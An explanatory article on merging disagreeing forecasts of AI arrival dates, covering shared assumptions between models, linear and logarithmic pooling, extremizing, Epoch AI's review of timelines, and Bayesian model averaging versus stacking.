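# Combining disagreeing AI forecasts when the models share assumptions

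## What is a combined AI forecast, and what is a shared assumption?

A combined AI forecast merges several estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some capability into one set of probabilities. Forecasters combine estimates because they differ, often by decades, and there is no settled way to tell in advance which one is right. Merging helps when the estimates go wrong for different reasons, because their errors partly cancel. If they all rest on the same dataset or trend, merging doesn't remove the errors that come from it, and the agreement between the estimates can look like stronger evidence than it is.

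Two sets of forecasts from 2026 show how far apart the estimates can be. In April and May, a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median expert's date was 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). In August, three members of the AI Futures Project, which builds quantitative models of AI progress, published dates for an "automated coder". Lifland's median was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive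 during 2027, so long as nobody deliberately slows the work down.

### Different definitions and different beliefs

Some of that gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An automated coder only has to be good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One person could consistently forecast the coder for 2029 and AGI for 2050.

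The conditions differ too. The panel's 2050 is the median date on the supposition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same supposition the experts put 25% on arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the supposition and leaves about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date slides to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians of separate answers.)

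Wording alone can have a larger effect. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. The two dates are 56 years apart, though one would expect them to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

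Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about the world. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in mid-2028 and Lifland in mid-2030, though both used the same milestone and the same model. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project traced much of the difference to two numbers. Kokotajlo's settings gave June 2028. Lifland's estimate that AI abilities double slightly more slowly moved the date to October 2028, and his view that an automated coder must handle much longer tasks moved it to December 2029. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, report more broadly that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

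Anyone who combines forecasts first has to make sure they define the predicted event the same way. The average of a date for automated coding and a date for the automation of all office work does not forecast either event.

### Distributions, weights and scores

A forecast of an arrival date is a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible dates, including "never". If we draw it as a curve, the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event happens between them. The cumulative form is often easier to read. It is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the event has happened by date t, where T is the unknown arrival date. F never falls as t moves later, and it levels off below 1 if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

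The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. The 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 0.1 to the date at which it reaches 0.9, and leaves a 10% chance on either side. Here are the August forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by (median) | 90% by | Length of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
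| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three medians lie within 26 months of one another, but the forecasters disagree more than this suggests. Lifland gives a 10% chance that the coder arrives after October 2070 or never, while Kokotajlo gives the same chance to everything after April 2030.

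This is why the analyst Tom Adamczewski advises against reducing a survey to its median year. In his re-analysis of earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey, excerpted in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), he instead gives two points on the cumulative curve, a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. The width of one person's distribution and the spread between people are separate quantities, and a single median shows neither.

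A component model is any model or forecast that goes into a combination. The combined forecast is the single distribution that results. A component's weight is its share of influence on that result, and the weights sum to one. For example, Lifland put the chance of an automated coder by early 2030 at 50%, Halstead at 60% and Kokotajlo at about 90%. A plain weighted average, the simplest of several ways to merge probabilities, gives about 67% with equal weights, and 60% with a weight of 0.6 on Lifland and 0.2 on each of the others. A component can itself be a weighted combination. Each of these three forecasters had already blended three methods of estimating when the coder will arrive, using weights he chose himself, before adjusting the result by judgment.

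To say whether one forecast did better than another we need a score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Certainty in the right outcome earns 0, anything less earns a negative number, and higher is better. (For a date, the height of the probability curve at the actual date takes the place of the probability.)

The November update supplies an example. In August, even the fastest of the group's model distributions put less than 4% on AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In November the authors concluded that this had probably happened. Call the probability 4% exactly, and imagine a rival who had said 40%. If the speed-up is real, the natural logarithms are:

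- ln 0.04 = −3.22 for the forecast of 4%
- ln 0.40 = −0.92 for the forecast of 40%

If the speed-up had stayed below 1.7, the scores would have been ln 0.96 = −0.04 and ln 0.60 = −0.51. So the more confident forecaster could have beaten the other by about half a point but risked trailing by 2.3. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is p but announces q expects to score p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is largest when q equals p.

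The outcome in this example is itself an estimate, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that total speed-up at Anthropic was a factor of roughly 2, and would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3.

### The kinds of forecast that people combine

Compute models anchored on the brain start with an estimate of the computation a human brain performs, or of the computation needed to train something like one, and then estimate when AI developers will have that much. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach back to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Other models have a similar structure but don't use the brain. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* describes one from the research group Epoch, which estimates the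 required computation from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's computation and its performance.

In a base-rate model, the forecaster picks a class of comparable events, such as ambitious research goals, works out how often they have succeeded per year, and applies that rate to AI. This method uses almost no information about the technology itself.

Benchmark extrapolation extends a trend in test results to the level that seems to match the milestone. For coding, forecasters rely most on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Revenue extrapolation applies the same method to AI companies' revenue. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually,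 would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if that growth rate held. The group gives the method some weight but admits that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually flattened out.

Expert surveys summarize the judgments of many researchers, so their results depend on who replies. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts round had a 10% response rate, and the team behind it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Crowd forecasts come from websites such as Metaculus, which merge probabilities posted by volunteers. These forecasts may be skewed the opposite way, since the volunteers seem to be unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

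### How forecasts come to share an assumption

Forecasts from sources as different as a survey respondent, a revenue curve and a compute model can still depend on the same assumption. A shared assumption is a premise, dataset, definition or method on which several component models depend. It may well be true, but comparing those models with one another can't test it, because they all rely on it.

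Forecasters most obviously share data. METR's November report was the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's latest shift, and many other people re-evaluated their timelines in response to it, as thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, recounts. Ten people who shorten their forecasts after reading one report have not found ten pieces of evidence. Here they could not check most of it either, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. (thezvi's own complaint is that much of the news was available months earlier to anyone who listened to the companies, so the report may deserve less of the credit than it got.)

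Models can also share a functional form, meaning the shape of the curve fitted to the data. A curve with a constant doubling time and a curve whose doublings keep getting shorter can fit much the same past data and then diverge. In the AI Futures Project's model, the parameter that controls this choice can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If every modeler picks the same shape, comparing their forecasts won't reveal this 21-year uncertainty, even though it remains unresolved.

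A shared target definition, by contrast, can make even correct forecasts misleading. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting political events) forecast when AGI would arrive, using Metaculus's definition. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If so, the panel and the Metaculus forecasters could both be right about their question and still give a reader who cares about jobs the same wrong impression.

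Forecasts can also share a condition. All three of the August forecasts for the automated coder assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. The AI Futures Project says that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, and that some of its authors had been assuming it all along. If a government slowed development, a reader who took the dates as unconditional predictions would find all three too early.

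Finally, forecasters read each other's forecasts. Kokotajlo estimated that AI's boost to programmers doubles every five months. His own reading of the survey data suggested a shorter doubling time, but he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring was sensible, but it means his estimate and Lifland's are no longer independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the circle of people most alarmed about AI "a small world", and several of the best-known short-timeline forecasts come from it.

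### Errors with a common cause

A common-cause error is an error that appears in several forecasts because they share an assumption. Errors in the same direction suggest a common-cause error but don't prove one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected slower AI progress than occurred. They may have shared a false premise, or they may have underestimated progress for separate reasons.

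The same doubt applies to agreement about the future. In August the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when the automated coder would arrive: the time-horizon trend, the boost that AI gives to programmers, and company revenue. The dates were close together. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. But all three methods use the same model of AI progress and the same projections of computing power, and each author supplied the guesses for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland and Halstead stretched their forecasts towards later dates to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

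Sarma and colleagues make a similar inference on a larger scale. They treat surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent approaches, so they take the shift towards earlier dates in all three as a stronger signal, though they warn that all the methods share significant limitations. How much stronger the signal is depends on how independent the approaches are, and someone who trades in a prediction market may well have already read the survey and the compute model. If every model in a combination makes the same assumption, what can we still learn from their weights and their agreement?

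## How are several probability forecasts merged into one?

The value of agreement between models depends partly on the rule used to merge their forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo put the probability of an automated coder by early 2030 at 50%, 60% and about 90%. A plain weighted average of these gave 67%, and another common rule gives 70%. That difference hardly matters, but when forecasts lie decades apart, one rule can produce a very wide combined forecast and another a narrow one from the same inputs.

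### Three rules

Statisticians call the weighted average a linear pool. For component models with cumulative curves F₁ to Fₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

For each date, we take each model's probability that the event has happened by then, multiply it by the model's weight, and add the results. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) that the same formula describes the forecast of someone who believes that one of the models is true but doesn't know which. Each weight is then the probability that person assigns to that model being true.

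The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. If f₁ to fₙ are the probability curves (densities), the combined curve is

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ

where the constant c brings the total area back to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of log densities, which explains the name. For a yes-or-no event this amounts to a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The three forecasters' odds are 1, 1.5 and 9. Their product is 13.5, the cube root of that is about 2.4, and odds of 2.4 correspond to the 70% above.

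Quantile averaging works on dates. Write Qᵢ(p) for the date at which forecast i reaches probability p. Then

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

so that medians of 2032 and 2052 average to 2042, and every other percentile works the same way. On a graph of the cumulative curves, the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging horizontally, in the terms of *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023).

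Suppose one model gives a normal distribution centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another gives one centred on 2052 with a standard deviation of 6. With equal weights, the combined forecasts are:

| Rule | 10% by | Median | 90% by | Length of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2029 | 2039 | 2057 | 28 years |
| Logarithmic pool of the densities | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 | 10 years |
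| Geometric mean of odds, date by date | 2035 | 2039 | 2042 | 7 years |
| Quantile averaging | 2036 | 2042 | 2048 | 12 years |

(The third row treats "has it happened by this date?" as a separate yes-or-no question for every date. It is a close relative of the logarithmic pool but, as the numbers show, not the same thing.)

The linear pool keeps both peaks, with 25% of its probability before 2032 and 25% after 2052. Its median is about 2039, which falls between the peaks. The first model gives about a 1% chance of a later date, and the second about a 1% chance of an earlier one, so quoting only the median would mean reporting a date to which both models give little probability.

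The other rules produce a single peak in between. The logarithmic pool's peak is closer to 2032 because the pool gives more weight to the narrower of two normal distributions. Here the first model has half the standard deviation of the second, so it counts four times as much. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool and a variance that is never larger. The rules differ most in the tails. The chance of arrival after 2052 is 50% in the second model, 25% in the linear pool, about 1% under quantile averaging and roughly 1 in 80,000 in the logarithmic pool.

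Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, a linear pool of calibrated forecasts can be poorly calibrated, because disagreement between the components makes the pool wider than the evidence justifies. Partly for this reason, the two comparisons of simple averages that the review describes favoured quantile averaging. When the components are overconfident, however, the extra width is a useful correction.

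Linear pooling can widen a forecast, but the result may still be overconfident if the component forecasts are overconfident and resemble one another. The extra width comes entirely from disagreement between the components, and an assumption that all the models share produces no disagreement.

Quantile averaging can fail for AI timelines. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the event never happens has no date for the 90th percentile, so that percentile can't be averaged with other forecasters' dates.

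### What each rule preserves

All three rules preserve unanimity. If every forecaster submits the same distribution, the combined forecast is that distribution. The rules therefore add no confidence when ten models agree, whether the models share a premise or reached the same forecast through separate investigations.

The rules differ on two other properties. One is whether the result changes if we pool the forecasts before updating on new evidence instead of after. Say two forecasters put the chance of an event at 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by 4.

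- With the linear pool, pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 63%. Updating first gives 31% and 80%, which average to 55%.
- With the logarithmic pool, both orders give 57%.

The technical name for what the logarithmic pool has here is external Bayesianity. The linear pool lacks it because its weights stay at one half each, although the second forecaster expected the evidence more than the first did. (If the weights also move with the evidence, as they do in Bayesian model averaging, the two orders agree at 63%.)

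The other property is that merging outcomes before pooling should give the same result as merging them afterward. For example, the pooled chance of arrival between 2030 and 2049 should equal the pooled chance for the 2030s plus the pooled chance for the 2040s. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool doesn't. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts assigns 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives one third for every event. The geometric mean of odds gives about 32.5% for every event, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%.

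One can rescale the three numbers to add up to 1. The essay's author objects, in reply to a reader, that the answer then depends on which questions the experts are asked. The first event gets 32.5% if we ask them about it alone and 33.3% if we ask about all three, though nobody has learned anything new about it.

Koliander and colleagues prove that a rule can have both properties only if it copies one forecaster and ignores the rest. They call this "dictatorship" pooling and note that it satisfies ten of the twelve properties on their list, so counting properties is a poor way to choose a rule. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a broader objection from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek. They argue that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one person's probabilities. This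 objection is fair when the combined forecast is a summary of opinion, but less persuasive once a reader adopts it as their own probability and plans around it.

The choice between the rules should depend on where the numbers came from. If exactly one of several models is right, averaging their probabilities follows from the laws of probability. If each number is a person's overall judgment, an extreme one may reflect knowledge that the others lack, and the logarithmic pool gives it much more influence than averaging does. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while a plain average would give 25%. This sensitivity is a weakness when the extreme forecaster is wrong. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can pull the result arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly zero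 makes the combined probability zero.

### Extremizing

An average always lies between the highest and lowest forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Forecasters then use extremizing, which pushes the averaged probability further from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, and an average of 30% becomes 16%.

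*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows when this makes sense. Two experts start at 50% on a claim, collect evidence independently, and each end up at 25%. To move from even odds to 1:3, each must have found evidence that favours "false" by a factor of 3. Since the findings are independent, together they favour "false" by a factor of 9. Someone who had seen both would say 10%, but every rule described so far returns 25%.

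Suppose instead that both experts had read the same report. Then there is only one finding, with a factor of 3, so the right answer is 25%. Lowering the combined forecast to 10% would count the report twice. We can't distinguish the two cases from the forecasts alone, because both experts say 25% in each case.

The starting point matters as well. If the experts had begun at 10% and independently moved up to 25%, each would have found evidence in favour, and the two findings together would justify 50%. Extremizing away from 50% would wrongly push the forecast below 25%. The exact rule for independent evidence adds each forecaster's shift in log odds to the log odds they all started from. Koliander and colleagues call the general version multiplicative pooling. It requires a known common starting point, and for questions such as "AGI by 2040?" there isn't an obvious one.

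Real forecasters usually share some of their information and hold some privately. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) builds a statistical model of this and reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes the general pattern that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Forecasters who read METR's reports, use the same model and defer to one another's estimates are much more like the close collaborators.

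Averaging log odds can still work better than averaging probabilities when forecasters share information. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* posted a simulation in which every expert watches the same process but stops at a different, random time, so the last to stop knows everything the others know. Extremizing isn't justified in that case, but averaging log odds still did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had watched longer.

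### Epoch AI's review of timelines

Epoch AI applied two of these rules in a review of forecasts of transformative or general AI. The forecasts were made up to about 2022, so their predicted dates are outdated, but Epoch AI was unusually open about its arithmetic. Eight staff members weighted each forecast, and Epoch AI averaged the weights. It then merged five explicit models with a linear pool and five judgment-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds.

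| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (computation needed to match the brain or evolution) | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (base rates for ambitious research) | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (how often the economy has changed its mode of growth) | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model (rate of major discoveries) | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 25% | 0.03 |

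The judgment-based forecasts came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, Cotra herself and the writer Holden Karnofsky. The combined median was 2089 for the model-based forecasts and 2045 for the judgment-based ones.

It would be easy to blame the 44-year gap on the two rules, but the inputs differ as well. To separate the two effects, we can apply both rules to the probabilities that Epoch AI lists for each set:

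| Forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Epoch AI's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, by 2050 | 29% | 24% | 27% (linear) |
| Five models, by 2100 | 51% | 51% | 54% (linear) |
| Five judgments, by 2050 | 57% | 57% | 57% (geometric) |
| Five judgments, by 2100 | 85% | 88% | 88% (geometric) |

For 2050, changing the merging rule shifts the models' combined probability by about five points and the judgments' by less than one. The two sets are about 30 points apart, so nearly all of the gap comes from the inputs. By 2100 the models reach 51% under either rule, so their median falls shortly before 2100.

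The published figures for the models don't match the linear column because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the known points of each forecast and then averaged the curves. The fitting raised the published average for 2030 to 8%, which is higher than any average of the five listed probabilities (8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%) with these weights. Epoch AI warns that the curves probably misrepresent some of the forecasters' beliefs.

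Quantile averaging would have changed the result more. Two of the models have medians after 2100 and a third has a median after 3000, so the average of the five medians would be later than 2101.

The weights matter more than the choice between the two pools, at least for 2050. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. The linear pool gives a 16% chance by 2050 with the first person's full set of weights and 41% with the second person's. Epoch AI concluded that its results depended even more on the aggregation method than on the weights. That may be true for the far tails, where a few models' forecasts extend over centuries, but not for 2050.

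Extremizing would have suited the judgment-based forecasts poorly because the forecasters relied partly on the same information. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own biological anchors model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the first table. Squaring the odds would have made the combined forecast look far more certain, turning the published 25% by 2030 into 10% and the 88% by 2100 into 98%.

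### Do the models divide up the possibilities?

Epoch AI justified the linear pool for its models by the law of total probability. Each model starts from different assumptions, it reasoned, so the chance of transformative AI (TAI) is

P(TAI) = P(A₁) × P(TAI | A₁) + … + P(A₅) × P(TAI | A₅)

where Aᵢ stands for "the assumptions of model i hold" and the weight of each model stands in for P(Aᵢ). The law is sound, but it has two conditions. No two of the sets of assumptions can hold together, and at least one of them must hold.

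More than one of the five models could be right. Enough computation might produce transformative AI by the route that the biological anchors model describes, and scientists might also learn to emulate a brain. If both routes are open, transformative AI arrives by whichever is faster. The chance by 2050 is then at least 47%, the higher of the two models' figures, and would be 60% if the routes were independent. A linear pool of these two models, in proportion to their weights, gives only 46% because it averages the two forecasts when it should take the earlier arrival. Epoch AI partly acknowledges this problem when it says that the emulation model perhaps gives only a latest date, in case other methods fail.

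The base-rate models fit the formula even less well. *Semi-informative priors* makes no rival claim about how AI will arrive, so it could still be right if Cotra is right about computation.

The five models also don't cover every possibility. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate, then rescaled the answers to sum to one. Someone who gave each model a 5% chance of being accurate would end up with the same weights, 0.2 each, as someone who gave each 20%, even though the first person believes all five are probably wrong.

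This omission can change the forecast substantially. If there is a 20% chance that none of the five sets of assumptions holds, the models cover only the other 80%. Their combined forecast of 29% by 2050 then contributes 23 percentage points, and the total could be from 23% to 43%, depending on what happens in the cases that no model describes. Epoch AI cautioned against reading its weights as exact probabilities and offered them as a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each model. With weights of that kind, the weighted average is a reasonable summary of the staff's trust, but the law of total probability no longer justifies it.

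## What do the weights in Bayesian model averaging and stacking mean?

Epoch AI asked its staff for weights, but statisticians who have data usually calculate them. The two main methods are Bayesian model averaging and stacking. In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is the probability that it is true, assuming that one model in the set is true. In stacking, the weights are those that make the combined forecast predict best. Both methods produce a linear pool, but given the same data, one can put nearly all the weight on a single model while the other splits it almost evenly.

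### Bayesian model averaging step by step

The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each of the K models a prior probability P(Mₖ) before looking at the data. The priors sum to one.
2. Work out how probable each model made the data. Most models have adjustable parameters θ, such as a growth rate, so this is an average over all their possible values, weighted by how plausible each value seemed beforehand: p(data | Mₖ) = ∫ p(data | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood.
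3. Multiply each prior by the marginal likelihood and divide by the total, so that the results sum to one: wₖ = P(Mₖ) p(data | Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) p(data | Mⱼ). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of model k given the data.
4. Average the models' forecasts with these weights.

Few analysts think hard about the prior probability they give each model in Bayesian model averaging. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, note that the available software typically gives every model the same prior by default. With equal priors, the marginal likelihoods alone determine the weights.

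The marginal likelihood penalises unnecessary flexibility. Take two models of how often an AI system solves tasks of a certain length. The rigid model fixes the success rate at 50%, while the flexible model treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. If the system solves 5 tasks out of 10, the rigid model assigns that exact sequence of successes and failures a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the flexible model assigns it 1 in 2,772. The flexible model can fit the observed rate, but it also spreads probability over rates like 5% and 95%, which fit the results badly. With equal priors, the flexible model gets a weight of 0.27. If the system solves 8 tasks, the flexible model's probability rises to 1 in 495 and its weight to 0.67, because its better fit now outweighs the penalty for spreading probability over so many rates.

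The same averaging makes the weight depend on parameter priors that may be close to arbitrary. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that has a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the data place between −1 and 1. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 100 hardly changes the model's forecast, since both priors are nearly flat over that range, but it cuts the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 10. A weight of 0.5 would fall to 0.09, or to 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1,000.

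### How fast the weights become extreme

The logarithm of the marginal likelihood equals the sum of the log scores that the model would have earned by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. Small differences in score therefore pile up. Say that one model beats another by 0.05 per observation on average, which is about the difference between giving the actual outcomes 52.5% and giving them 50%. After n observations it leads by 0.05n, and with equal priors its weight is

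w = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05n))

The better model's weight comes to 0.73 after 20 observations and 0.993 after 100. The calculation only compares the models with each other, so the weight would reach 0.993 even if both were badly false.

It also assumes that the observations are independent. If 100 observations come in 20 groups of five, and a shared measurement error makes the five results in each group identical, the analyst has only 20 independent observations, and the weight should be 0.73.

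METR's time-horizon data have this problem in several forms. The roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each (METR, 2026). AI systems also attempt the same task repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so they fitted a model that gives less influence to tasks with many runs. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's figure, so any error in that figure applies to every AI system that attempts the task.

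### Three cases

Whether a weight can be the probability that its model is true depends on how the models relate to reality. Bernardo and Smith distinguish three cases, and *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) discusses what the weights mean in each.

In the M-closed case, the true model is in the set but the analyst doesn't know which one it is, like someone trying to work out which of six known dice a friend is rolling. Here the weight is the probability that the model is the true one, given the data and the priors.

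In the M-complete case, a true model exists and the analyst can conceive of it but can't use it, for example because it would take too long to compute. The candidate models are stand-ins that the analyst knows are false, so each has zero probability of being true. Le and Clarke describe the prior weight in this case as a sort of "pseudo-belief", meaning how much the analyst would rely on the model for predictions before seeing any data.

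In the M-open case, the true model is not in the set and nobody can write it down. Le and Clarke use the term more narrowly than Bernardo and Smith, only for problems in which we can't even suppose that a true model exists. The weights then only specify one way of mixing the predictions, and we can judge them only by how well the mixture predicts.

AI timelines are M-open on either definition. The date of an automated coder depends on investment, chip supply, new research ideas and government decisions, and nobody has written down a model of all of these. A forecaster can still sensibly give a probability to a coarse claim, such as "the time horizon's doubling time will stay constant until 2030", because the claim will turn out true or false. But a model that produces a distribution of dates contains many more assumptions than the claim it is based on.

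Bayesian model averaging doesn't become hesitant when every candidate is false. Compared with the true process, each false model loses some average amount of log score per observation, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As observations accumulate, the model with the smallest loss pulls ahead of the others in the same way as in the 0.05 example, and its weight tends to one. A weight of 0.993 then means that this model is very likely the least bad in the set at predicting this kind of data. (To the extent that a false premise costs all the candidates equally, it has no effect on the weights at all.)

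### Stacking

Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 to combine single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. Their version scores the combination, whereas Bayesian model averaging scores each model separately and converts the totals into weights.

A flexible model could earn a high score by fitting quirks of the data it was built on, so the method uses leave-one-out scoring. The analyst removes observation i, fits each model to the others, and records the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that model k gives to the removed observation. After doing this for all n observations, the analyst chooses the weights that maximise

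(1/n) Σᵢ log( w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ) )

subject to no weight being negative and the weights summing to one. Refitting every model n times is slow, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation that fits each model once and then adjusts the results for each missing observation.

Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give the same models very different weights. In a small example, two models forecast 100 yes-or-no events. One always gives a probability of 80% and the other always gives 20%, and 55 of the events happen. The 80% model gave the actual outcome four times the other model's probability on 55 events and a quarter of it on the other 45, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Bayesian model averaging therefore gives it practically all the weight and forecasts 80% for the next event. Stacking gives it 0.58 and the other model 0.42, which produces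 a forecast of 55%. Stacking has the better average log score on the 100 events, at −0.69 compared with −0.85 for Bayesian model averaging.

Pseudo-BMA is a compromise between them. It keeps the Bayesian formula for the weights but replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of the leave-one-out probabilities. If Lₖ is model k's total leave-one-out log score, then

wₖ = e^(Lₖ) / Σⱼ e^(Lⱼ)

This removes most of the sensitivity to parameter priors, but the weights still become extreme quickly because they depend exponentially on a total score. A refinement called pseudo-BMA+ accounts for how the total would vary with different data. It repeatedly assigns random weights to the observations, calculates the model weights each time, and averages the results, which pulls the model weights away from 0 and 1.

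### What the simulations found

Yao and colleagues tested these methods on artificial data, so they knew the true distribution. In their simplest test, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means were the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them were false.

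The candidate centred on 3 scores 0.08 lower per observation than the truth, and the one centred on 4 scores 0.18 lower. On typical data, Bayesian model averaging therefore gives the candidate at 3 a weight of about 0.88 after 20 observations and more than 0.999 after 100. A mixture of the two, with weights of roughly 0.6 on the candidate at 3 and 0.4 on the one at 4, scores only about 0.01 lower than the truth. Over 500 repetitions, with sample sizes from 3 to 200, stacking scored better than Bayesian model averaging except in extremely small samples.

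They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the candidate centred on 4. In theory, copies make no difference to stacking, because they don't add new mixtures to choose from. But in Bayesian model averaging with equal priors, each copy gets its own share of prior probability. With one copy of the candidate at 4, the better candidate at 3 typically has a Bayesian weight of 0.82. With five copies, this falls to 0.47 with no new data. Statisticians have proposed priors that correct for this by giving less probability to models that resemble one another, but the analyst has to notice and measure the resemblance.

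Another test used regressions with 15 explanatory variables, all of which mattered. When each candidate model used only one of them, and was therefore false, stacking had the best predictive scores even for small samples. Bayesian model averaging beat picking a single model, but that advantage disappeared as the sample grew and the average converged on a single model.

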